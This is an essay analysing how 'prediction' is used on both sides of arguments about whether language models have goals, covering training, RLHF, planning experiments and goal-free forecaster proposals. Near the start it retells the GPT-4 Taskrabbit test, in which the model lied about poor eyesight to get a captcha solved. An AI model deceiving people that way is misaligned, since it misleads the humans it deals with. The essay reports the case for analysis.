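# What "prediction" means in arguments about whether AI systems have goals

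## Two opposite conclusions drawn from one word

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Engineers call this prediction. Statisticians use the same word for a forecast, and some neuroscientists use it for what they consider the brain's main function. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as AI "agents", programs that carry out multi-step tasks using a web browser or a code editor. Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether such systems have goals, meaning outcomes that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. Both sides argue from the fact that language models predict.

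### The two arguments

The no-goals argument runs:

1. A language model is a predictor.
2. All that a predictor does is estimate what comes next. It does not try to bring anything about.
3. Therefore a language model has no goals.

The no-goals argument is usually made in passing, in remarks about how chatbots work. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) challenges a well-known story about GPT-4, an OpenAI model that got a worker on the hiring site Taskrabbit to solve a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out robots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Popular versions of the story leave out that the testers had told the model to use Taskrabbit and had given it a false name. The essay explains the lie by saying that chatbots produce words that sound plausible because they are statistically likely, and that poor eyesight is a likely reason for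 a person to need help with a captcha. It concludes, partly from cases like this one, that current systems show no evidence of having developed goals or desires of their own. Only the point about likelihood belongs to the no-goals argument, because the point about instructions concerns where a goal came from, not whether there was one.

Inferring that AI systems have no goals because they are predictors can affect how seriously people take the risks of AI. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) points out that if everyone came to believe that AI systems are just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why such systems might pose an existential threat. The paper rejects this claim. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* complains that newspapers eagerly print it, and says that, if true, it would be grounds for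 dismissing warnings about AIs acting against human interests.

The conclusion that AI systems have no goals can also be reached without appealing to prediction. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post by a theoretical computer scientist, argues that computers have no wants because they are devices for following simple instructions. One reader replied that brains may be doing computation too, in which case computation can evidently give rise to wants. Whoever is right, a flaw in the argument from prediction leaves open whether AI systems have goals.

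The agency argument goes the other way:

1. An agent is a system that minimises prediction error.
2. A language model minimises prediction error.
3. Therefore a language model is an agent, or will become one.

Its opening premise comes from active inference, the theory that living things perceive and act for the same reason, to reduce the mismatch between the sensations they expect and the ones they get. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), a brain whose prediction fails can either revise its internal model or act to make the prediction come true.

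Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) give the closest published version of the whole argument in *Predictive Minds*. They argue that language models already fit the active inference picture, except that the effects of a model's output rarely feed back to it. At the time, developers trained a new generation only about once a year. If that feedback loop closes, Kulveit et al. expect error minimisation alone to produce a drive to change the world, without anyone setting out to build an agent. Despite its title, *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, a forum essay on the same ideas, adds the caveat that none of this means GPT will "want" anything or become a classical agent with a goal.

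### Where the meaning shifts

Both arguments risk equivocation, in which an argument depends on a word changing meaning between steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone reasons that death is the end of life, that the end of life is happiness, and that death must therefore be happiness. "End" means the last event in the first premise and the purpose in the second. If the word has the same meaning in both, the argument is valid but one premise is false, because happiness is not the last event of life and death is not its purpose. Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad reasoning, describes this as the usual pattern, in which the argument is either invalid or has a false premise, depending on how the ambiguous word is read.

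In the no-goals argument, the meaning of "predictor" changes at the second premise. A language model is a predictor in the sense that it assigns probabilities to the next token. The claim that predictors do not try to bring anything about is plausible for a weather forecaster, who reports the chance of rain without trying to change it. But when a chatbot writes a reply, there is no independent next word for it to report on. The software around the model picks a token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, so the "prediction" helps produce what it was about. The forecaster example therefore doesn't settle whether a chatbot tries to bring anything about.

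The agency argument also changes meaning at its second premise. For an organism, prediction error is a gap between expected and actual sensation, and the organism can shrink it by changing what it senses. For a language model in its initial training, prediction error is a score that a program computes over a fixed body of text. Nothing the model puts out alters that text, which leaves only one remedy, adjusting the model. (Michael Anderson and Tony Chemero had already charged predictive theories of the brain with a conflation of this sort.)

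The two senses can appear within a few lines of each other. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2025) writes that an organism needs to predict its sensations much as language models predict text, then immediately gives the difference. A language model's predictions depend on past text and the statistics of language, but an organism's must also meet the requirement that its future sensations be the kind it has when its body is in a steady state. That requirement functions as a goal would, and readers who notice only the comparison will miss it.

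An author can answer a charge of equivocation by adding a premise that connects the two senses. Kulveit and colleagues do this with their loop, in which a model's outputs feed back into later training. Their conclusion depends on whether developers run these systems that way, which evidence can support or undermine.

### Four senses and four questions

Four uses of "prediction" matter here:

- Next-token prediction is assigning probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far.
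- Bayesian forecasting is reporting the probability of an event, given a prior and the evidence.
- Predictive processing is the theory that brains work by reducing the mismatch between expected and actual sensory input; active inference extends it to action, which reduces the mismatch by changing the input.
- Control as inference is choosing actions by computing which actions are probable on the assumption that things go well.

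Four questions tell them apart:

1. What does the system predict?
2. Can its output affect the thing it predicts?
3. When prediction and outcome differ, what changes?
4. Where does a preference enter, if one does?

The weather forecaster who says it will rain and a host who says dinner will be at eight are both making statements about the future, and grammar alone would not distinguish them. The forecaster cannot affect the rain, revises the method after a week of wrong forecasts, and keeps any preference for sunshine out of the figures. The host chose the hour by preference and controls when dinner is served, so if the potatoes are still raw at half past seven, the host turns up the heat rather than changing the announcement.

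The question about preference is the hardest to answer for language models. One commenter on the forum essay argued that a model that has read "The cat sat on" wants to observe "the mat" and acts to bring that about, because active inference treats a desire as a high probability assigned to an observation. By that definition, every probability the model assigns counts as a desire, including the probability of a disaster in a story about one.

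### Terms from probability and philosophy

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of B cases in which A also holds, or P(A and B) divided by P(B). A language model outputs probabilities of this form, where A is the next token and B is the text so far.

A prior is the probability of a hypothesis before considering some piece of evidence, and a posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for a hypothesis H after evidence E: P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Suppose a train runs late one day in ten, and the station board shows a delay on eight in ten late days and, by mistake, on one in ten punctual days. The prior for lateness is 10%. Once the board shows a delay, the posterior is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. As Kenny notes, writers on active inference use "belief" and "probability distribution" interchangeably, so a "belief"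 in that literature need not be what a person would call an opinion.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, defines it for discrete outcomes as

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In plain terms, p is how often things happen, q is how often someone expects them, and the divergence is the average extra surprise that comes from expecting q. It is zero only when the two agree. For a fair coin and an observer who expects heads 90% of the time, it comes to about 0.51. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time and the observer thinks it fair, the figure is about 0.37, so the order matters. An observer who gives zero probability to something that does happen incurs an infinite divergence.

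One can bring the number down by correcting the expectation, which moves q towards p, or by changing the world, which moves p towards q, and nothing in the formula favours either way.

Philosophers call this choice direction of fit and illustrate it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. As Thompson (1998) retells it in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and lists what is in the basket. When list and basket don't match, the detective corrects the list and the shopper changes the basket. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts mental states the same way. Beliefs, like the detective's list, are supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match desires. Sobel and Copp (2001) argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that this distinction fails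 as a definition of belief and desire, but it is still useful for asking what gets corrected after a mismatch.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A next-token distribution has the same mathematical form: the preceding text is the situation, and each possible next token is an action. Having a policy isn't evidence of having a goal, since a rule that picks actions at random is also a policy.

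### What exactly is the predictor?

The sentence "the model minimises prediction error" doesn't make clear what does the minimising. In training, a program measures how low a probability the model gave the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to reduce that figure, the training objective, over a great many examples. The trained system need not represent or pursue that objective. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the point by comparison with people, who do not feel that they are predicting anything when they work through a sum. Feelings are weak evidence about mechanism, but even without them, knowing what pressure shaped a system is not enough to know what the system does inside.

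A deployed system combines the trained model with instructions, tools, stored notes and a rule for picking tokens. Lin (2026) observes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a model in a loop with tools can implement a policy over actions, even though each call to it is still next-token prediction. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects the code-writing model Codex to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a benchmark of genomics questions, while language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

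The agency argument's second premise is therefore true of the training program and doubtful of the trained system, and it does not describe a chatbot with a browser. The no-goals argument has the reverse problem, because its premise is a fact about the trained model's output format but its conclusion is about whatever someone has built around the model.

### Three readings of "has a goal"

The word "goal" is as ambiguous as "prediction". On the behavioural reading, a system has a goal if it is useful to describe its behaviour in terms of one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, adopt this reading in the *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes and works around obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. Philosophers known as interpretationists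 go further and hold that having a desire is nothing more than behaving in complex ways that desires best explain. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Daniel Dennett keeps this reading from applying to everything by requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Even so, whether a system has a goal depends partly on who is describing it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

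On the stricter, representational reading, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the outcome and pushes behaviour towards it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the goal of running the Boston marathon in this way, as a mental state that steers a person towards actions likely to achieve it and away from others. A chess program that replayed memorised grandmaster games would play as if to win without representing winning, so it could pass the behavioural test and fail this one. Applying the representational test requires examining the system's internals. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this makes the question easier to answer for AI systems than one might expect, because researchers have complete access to those internals. They leave open whether the representations guide behaviour stably enough to count as desires. The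 representational reading also doesn't require a sophisticated mind. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats "goal" as a less loaded word than "desire" and allows that even a thermostat plausibly has representations.

On the strongest reading, the system cares whether the outcome comes about. In this "thick" sense, it might feel like something to an AI to have a goal thwarted. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, sets that sense aside and claims only the behavioural one. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, interviewed by Quanta Magazine, argues that a system cares only if it has to keep itself going and could fail, as a living body does. Nothing a language model writes puts its own continued existence at risk in that way. Caring in either sense is more than most philosophers require for desire, since most theories, according to *AI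 Wellbeing*, posit no necessary link between desire and conscious experience.

People who deny that AI systems have goals often mean that the systems don't care about anything, while people who warn about those goals usually mean how the systems behave. The forum essay can therefore forecast models that pull the world towards their predictions while denying that the models will want anything. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that the usual argument for an AI survival drive rests on a mistaken picture of intelligence, but added that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only role-playing.

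## Next-token prediction: what is trained, what is learned and what is sampled

People call language models predictors because of how developers train them. They keep using the name when a model writes its own text, and after developers retrain it to produce replies that people like, although its probabilities mean something different in each case. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token. A few lines later, it describes the model as completing a sentence by "predicting the next token to say", where "to say" changes the meaning of "predicting" from forecasting a token to choosing one.

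### Training: estimating text that already exists

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program works through an enormous collection of text, the corpus. At every position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program looks up which token the text really has there. It then computes the log loss:

loss = −ln q(actual token | text so far),

where q is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), 0.1 costs 2.30, and 0.99 costs only 0.01. The training objective is the average of this figure over whole documents, which Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write as

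L(q) = −E[ (1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ],

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of a document, the sum runs over all n of them, and E is the average over documents from the training data.

Average log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that in the corpus "The cat sat on the" continues with "mat" 60% of the time and "sofa" 40% of the time. A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. A more confident model that gives "mat" 90% and "sofa" 10% averages 0.98. The difference, 0.31, is the KL divergence between the real frequencies and the model's probabilities. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67, because the phrase has more than one continuation in the corpus.

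Training fits the ordinary idea of a prediction because when the guess and the text don't match, the program corrects the model, just as Anscombe's detective corrects the list. A bad guess doesn't change the text the model is given for its next guess, since the program supplies the real token, a method engineers call teacher forcing.

### Generation: writing text that does not exist yet

When a chatbot writes a reply, the next token doesn't exist yet, so the software draws one from the model's probabilities. If the model gave "mat" a 60% probability and the software draws "sofa", the 60% was not an error, and nothing corrects the model.

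How often the chatbot writes "sofa" also depends on a setting outside the model, which Lin calls the decoding policy. A greedy policy always takes the most likely token, so it never produces "sofa", even though the model gives that word a 40% probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises "mat" to 69%. The 40% was an estimate, in training, of how often people write "sofa" at this point, but in generation it is one input to the procedure that determines how often the chatbot does.

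In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes the bare model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities. In his view, it does nothing, and so has no behaviour to talk about, until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot needs an inner loop that keeps drawing tokens and an outer loop that alternates between the user's turns and the replies.

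Confusing training with generation causes trouble even in debates that aren't about goals. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) discusses a popular objection to language models, that small errors compound. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or more than 86%. This is a problem with generation, because a model with such a low error rate has learned its task well. Software that checks the output and backtracks might still get the right answer from it.

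Even a perfect one-step predictor becomes less accurate over many steps when it runs on its own outputs. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) fitted a predictor to a noisy series of numbers and recovered the true rule almost exactly. The predictor's squared error was 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 sixteen steps ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a puzzle to test whether training itself can fail. The puzzle uses a star with several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes. The model gets the centre, the tip of one arm and a shuffled list of all the connections, and has to write out the path from the centre to that tip. Finding the path is trivial when working backwards from the tip. Going forwards, the only hard step is the first, choosing the arm. Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct previous node, so for each later step it only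 needs to look up the connection leading outwards from that node. The paper calls this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

The researchers trained models of two different architectures until they fitted up to 200,000 examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models chose the right arm at about the rate expected by chance, which is one time in five for a star with five arms. When the researchers forced a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end. Models that learned to write the path in reverse solved the puzzle, so the failure was not due to a lack of ability. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), a wrong first step can lead to a series of further errors, because the model must then build on its own mistakes, and it saw only correct text in training.

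These models were trained to predict the next token, but they could not predict the one token that mattered. The term "next-token predictor" describes how a model was trained and leaves open what it learned.

### Reinforcement learning: probabilities tuned to reward

Most models that the public uses have had more training after pretraining. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, explains why a model with only pretraining makes an awkward assistant. A question about Rwanda's southern neighbour followed directly by its answer may not be a very likely sequence in the training corpus. Dialogue between two named characters, as in a play script, is a more familiar pattern. Developers could therefore put a hidden sample conversation with a knowledgeable AI before the user's question to make an answer the likely continuation.

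Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model instead of the prompt. People compare replies, developers turn those comparisons into a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. In the simplest version, the program has the model write a reply y to a prompt x and then moves the weights in the direction

(R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the reply, ∇ is the change in the weights that would raise the log probability fastest, R is the reward and b is the average reward. Pretraining uses the same gradient of a log probability, but always pushes upwards, and on text from the corpus. Here the text is the model's own, and a reply that scores below average becomes less likely.

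Imagine that in the corpus a quiz question leads to an answer 30% of the time and to another question 70% of the time. After RLHF the model may give an answer 99% of the time. As an estimate of the corpus that is badly wrong, and no part of the procedure treats it as an error. The numbers are now a policy that training has tuned to reward. (Developers often add a KL penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model, which gives the procedure a second description as Bayesian inference.)

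RLHF rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the idea that a real predictor survives underneath the assistant. Shanahan's 2022 paper says in a footnote that its account of what a language model does still holds after RLHF. This is right about the format, since the model still outputs one probability for each possible next token. But the paper also describes those probabilities as answers to a question about the statistics of human language, and they are no longer accurate answers for a model whose quiz answers went from 30% to 99%.

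### Why a one-step score does not mean one-step models

A natural worry, or hope, is that a system scored one token at a time can only ever think one token ahead. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the next-token losses add up to the loss on the whole document. Any pattern in how people write, including how they build an argument towards its conclusion, is therefore reflected in the next-token probabilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the chain-rule defence and point out that it establishes only what a next-token predictor could represent.

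Cao and Vempala prove that low next-token loss can limit how much a model's text differs from real text. They consider a "distinguisher", a program that reads some text and the k tokens after it and flags a fault, such as a bracket that never closes. Suppose it flags the model's text more often than real text, by an average margin α. Making the flagged continuations less likely then produces a better model, with a next-token loss at least α²/4k lower per token. So if no model of about the same size could lower the loss by that much, no distinguisher of limited size can flag the model's text more often than real text by a margin of α or more. Training doesn't require the distinguisher or any knowledge of what the fault might be.

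The formula also shows how weak the signal is. If a distinguisher can spot a fault with a margin of 0.1 across 100 tokens, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.000025 nats per token. A model can therefore predict the next word very well and still get a lot wrong across a paragraph.

The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at a given size. The star puzzle shows that training sometimes fails to do this. Another limit would remain even with better training. Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone writing such a sentence from scratch could pick two primes and multiply them, which is easy at any length. A model continuing the prompt has to factor the number, and a model of a given size will fail if the number is large enough. Even with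 these limits, training a model with a one-step loss does not restrict it to learning one-step structure.

### Experiments on looking ahead

Experiments can test whether real models prepare for later tokens. Almost all current language models are transformers, which compute a set of internal numbers, called hidden states, at each position in the text. The computation at later positions can use these numbers. Researchers had found that hidden states carry information about tokens several places ahead, and *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) examines two possible explanations. A model might compute something that is of no use for the current token because it will help later, which the paper calls pre-caching. Or the features that help with the current token might also be useful for later ones, which it calls breadcrumbs.

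Ordinary training allows pre-caching because the loss on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues removed this effect to produce "myopic" models, in which each position learns only from the loss on its own token. On one version of an artificial task that needed intermediate results from ten earlier positions, ordinary models reached a loss of 0.003, while myopic models got no lower than 1.03. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26.

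On ordinary text the difference was small. An ordinary model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) reached a loss of 3.28 and a myopic one reached 3.40, so the ordinary model typically gave the right token about 13% more probability. A model that could see only the current token scored 5.33. Breadcrumbs accounted for most of the apparent foresight at this scale. But pre-caching mattered more as models grew, and the largest model in the study had 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

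These tests used text that already existed, so a model could prepare for a later token but could not steer towards it. Steering is possible when a model writes rhyming verse, where a poet who improvises may reach the end of a line with no word that both rhymes and makes sense. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls something planning only if the model represents a future token at an earlier position and that representation influences the tokens leading up to it.

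The paper's example comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a method that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable components called features, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different second line that suited "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time, often in a new sentence that led up to it sensibly. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model sometimes improvises.

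Studies of models whose weights are public have had more mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) separates forward planning, in which the model settles on a rhyme early, from backward planning, in which it picks the words in between so as to reach that rhyme. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the forward half in Qwen-3, a family of Chinese models. Pushing the larger models towards a new rhyme at the line break did change the rhyme, and it changed the words in between as well. But when the researchers handed those altered words to a model without the push, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. If the words had been laying the ground for the new rhyme, the model should have carried on to it. (The paper warns that the 60% is inflated, because the researchers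 used only poems in which the model had rhymed successfully.)

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three model families at more than ten sizes. In all three, they could read the coming rhyme from the hidden states at the line break, more easily in larger models. They then replaced that information with information about a different rhyme. This changed the result substantially only in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model. The other models made almost no use of the information at the line break and instead used the rhyme word in the first line when producing the rhyme. If Ma and Rui had only read the hidden states, they would have reported planning in every family.

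Their result for Qwen-3 seems to conflict with the steering result. Perhaps strong enough steering can make a model use a representation that it doesn't normally use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the task matters too. It measured how much a model's early computation reveals about its later tokens. The link faded within a few tokens on one kind of artificial text but lasted much longer on a task that required looking ahead.

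Where planning does occur, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it bears directly on goals. On the representational reading, the "rabbit" features active at the line break come close to being a goal, for an outcome one line away. If the same features became active while the model was reading a human poet's couplet, they would be a guess about how the poet will finish, and the guess would be wrong if the poet wrote "habit". When the model is writing, the features shape the line so that it leads to "rabbit". The same representation can therefore work as a forecast or as a plan, depending on whether someone else supplies the next words. A planned rhyme is very different from an aim in the outside world, but it is enough to refute the claim that a system trained on next-token prediction cannot organise its output around a later result.

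### "Just" a next-token predictor

Shanahan's 2022 paper contains the best-known statement of the deflationary view. He wrote that someone who prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of the corpus. He denied that a bare model has real knowledge, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Grzankowski and colleagues read him as presenting the view that language models are just next-token predictors.

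Shanahan replied in 2024 that he had never held it. He regretted writing that tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction and would now say "cast as". He had meant to warn people about using words such as "belief" for systems so unlike the humans those words developed to describe. He thinks such words need fewer caveats as systems gain access to images and the web, the ability to run code and eventually bodies. He was writing about belief, but the same seems to apply to "goal".

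Grzankowski and colleagues' first argument against those who do hold the view is about function. What a thing is for can change, provided that people redesign it for the new use. Play-Doh began as wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the makers added colours and moulds. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the makers have hardly altered the basic formula, so by this standard it remains a product for displacing water. Language models resemble Play-Doh, because after pretraining developers optimise them to answer questions and give advice. The same reasoning explains why nobody says that a language model just multiplies numbers, although it does multiply them. Training adapted the multiplication to predicting words. Anyone who accepts that the model therefore predicts words needs a reason to deny that it also answers questions and gives advice, since later training adapted the prediction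 to those tasks.

The paper also argues that the label leaves too much unexplained. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so the label doesn't explain why only one of them can say how to whisk an egg. A defender could fairly reply that the two models learned to predict different texts, but this appeals to what the models learned, and saying that they "just" predict tokens was supposed to make that unnecessary. The paper compares this label to the "gene's eye view" in biology, on which natural selection acts only on genes. Biologists found that they also had to explain how genes work together in genomes and organisms. Similarly, a full account of a language model has to include the relations it has learned among words, sentences and paragraphs.

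Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object to inferring that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor from the fact that it is one. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player, and a van Gogh painting is both pigment in oil and a work of art. People who call chatbots "autocomplete on steroids" describe the mechanism correctly, but they don't argue for the further claim that chatbots are nothing more.

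A sceptic could supply the missing premise that next-token prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody knows how to show this. They add that the sceptic concedes the point if "everything the system does" includes understanding and answering questions, and begs the question if it doesn't. This is a little too quick, because a sceptic could describe the behaviour neutrally, as producing certain strings of text in certain circumstances, show that prediction accounts for all of it, and then argue that there is no reason to posit anything more. This argument from simplicity would not beg the question, but it would need the full explanation that nobody has, and the rhyme experiments suggest that such an explanation would have to mention words the model had selected in advance.

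### Training signals and goals

Some people grant that language models have a goal and say that it is to predict the next token. They infer this goal from what training rewards. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against that inference in a 2022 essay on reinforcement learning, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that pursues it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet that is not people's overriding aim.

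In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment are probably about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. It strengthens thoughts about the reward only if the robot was already having them. Reward also coincides with much else, so if the bin is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for going to red objects. To test whether a system seeks reward, Turner proposes checking whether it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

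The essay covers a family of methods that includes PPO, an algorithm developers have often used for RLHF. A forum post titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. If Gwern is right, that is because of how those algorithms work, so the inference from "training rewards X" to "the system pursues X" is still not valid in general, and one would have to check it case by case.

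Turner adds that a similar lesson applies to loss in pretraining, and the cat example supports this. A system that aimed to minimise prediction error in its own writing could assign all its probability to "mat", write "mat" every time and incur no loss. A perfectly trained model gives "sofa" its 40% probability, so under ordinary sampling it writes "sofa" 40% of the time, with an average loss of 0.67 nats. Minimising loss on the corpus therefore produces a model whose own writing is as unpredictable as the corpus. This counts against the agency argument's premise that a language model minimises prediction error, and equally against inferring from the training objective that the model can have no other aim.

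These replies show that "it has no goals" doesn't follow from "it predicts the next token", but they don't establish that any language model has goals. Play-Doh acquired a new function without acquiring desires, and a weather simulation can model a storm in detail without preferring that it make landfall in one place rather than another. Cappelen and Dever believe that ChatGPT has goals, but they argue for this separately, from how it behaves in conversation. Turner's point removes a reason for assigning a model one particular goal, but it doesn't give a reason for assigning a different one. The best evidence so far for anything goal-like is the planned rhyme, which was found through experiments on a model's internals and couldn't have been found by reading its training objective.

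## Bayesian forecasting: why a pure forecaster is said to want nothing

People who say that predictors want nothing usually have in mind something like a weather forecaster, whose forecasts have no effect on the rain.

An ideal Bayesian forecaster reports the posterior. Two such forecasters with the same prior and the same evidence give the same probability of rain, even if one is a farmer who needs it and the other is getting married outdoors, because their hopes don't enter the calculation.

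### Why honest reports score best

Real forecasters can deliberately misreport their beliefs, and a scoring rule is a way to discourage this. It scores each forecast on the reported probability and what then happened. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize the score they expect by reporting exactly what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report lowers that expected score.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is the log loss from pretraining with the sign reversed. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports r can expect a score of

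0.7 ln r + 0.3 ln(1 − r).

Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.611. Reporting 0.9 gives −0.765, because the small gain on rainy days doesn't make up for the heavy penalty on dry ones. The expression peaks where its slope, 0.7/r − 0.3/(1 − r), is zero, which happens only at r = 0.7. The honest report is also the best one for any other belief, so the log score is strictly proper.

Some rules that look sensible don't have this property. Suppose an employer pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 would earn an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting it honestly, 0.66 by reporting 0.9, and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of rain.

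Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who wants a high score does best by reporting the probability it believes, but that forecaster still has a goal. The calculation also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the chance of rain. A forecaster whose report could change the outcome might score higher by changing it. A forecaster with no goals would also have to be indifferent to its score. This is at least possible for a machine because, as Turner argued about reward, a system trained on a score need not pursue it.

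### True claims and likely sentences

Training also rewards a language model for accurate probabilities, but these are probabilities of what text comes next, not of whether the text is true. Imagine a tabloid that writes about celebrity couples, a tenth of whom have separated. It announces a split for 90% of the couples who have separated and for 60% of those who haven't. A model trained on the tabloid should assign a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 63%, to the next article announcing a split. A reader who sees the announcement should put the chance that it is true at 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%.

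Both figures are correct. The first is how likely the text is to make the claim, and the second is how likely the claim is to be true. A language model may well learn how often the tabloid is wrong, since that could help it predict later articles, but pretraining never requires it to produce the second figure.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed plan for building a forecaster without goals is the "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It would explain what people have observed instead of imitating or pleasing them. Researchers could use it to generate and assess hypotheses, and it could also serve as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer with more computing power because its training objective has a single best solution, whereas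 they think today's systems tend to become more deceptive.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Goal-directedness is preferring some outcomes to others and favouring behaviour that leads to them. The paper proposes pursuing intelligence, restricting affordances and removing goal-directedness as far as possible. It argues that an intelligent system with many affordances and no goals has no reason to use those affordances toward any particular outcome.

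They define a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. They say that a classifier trained with ordinary log loss has no such preference, but that one whose designers give one class double weight does. In the rain example, if rainy days count double, the expected score becomes 1.4 ln r + 0.3 ln(1 − r), and someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% does best to report 1.4/1.7, or about 82%. But this is a preference for forecasting rain, not for rain itself, just as a smoke alarm that goes off too easily is biased toward reporting fires without anyone thinking it wants them.

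Human writing causes two problems for the plan. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a system that learns to continue their text also learns how people pursue goals. Much of what they write is also false. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on it would repeat the claim. They propose rewriting the training data so that claims come with their sources, which they call contextualisation. For example, "the Sun revolves around the Earth" would become "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true.

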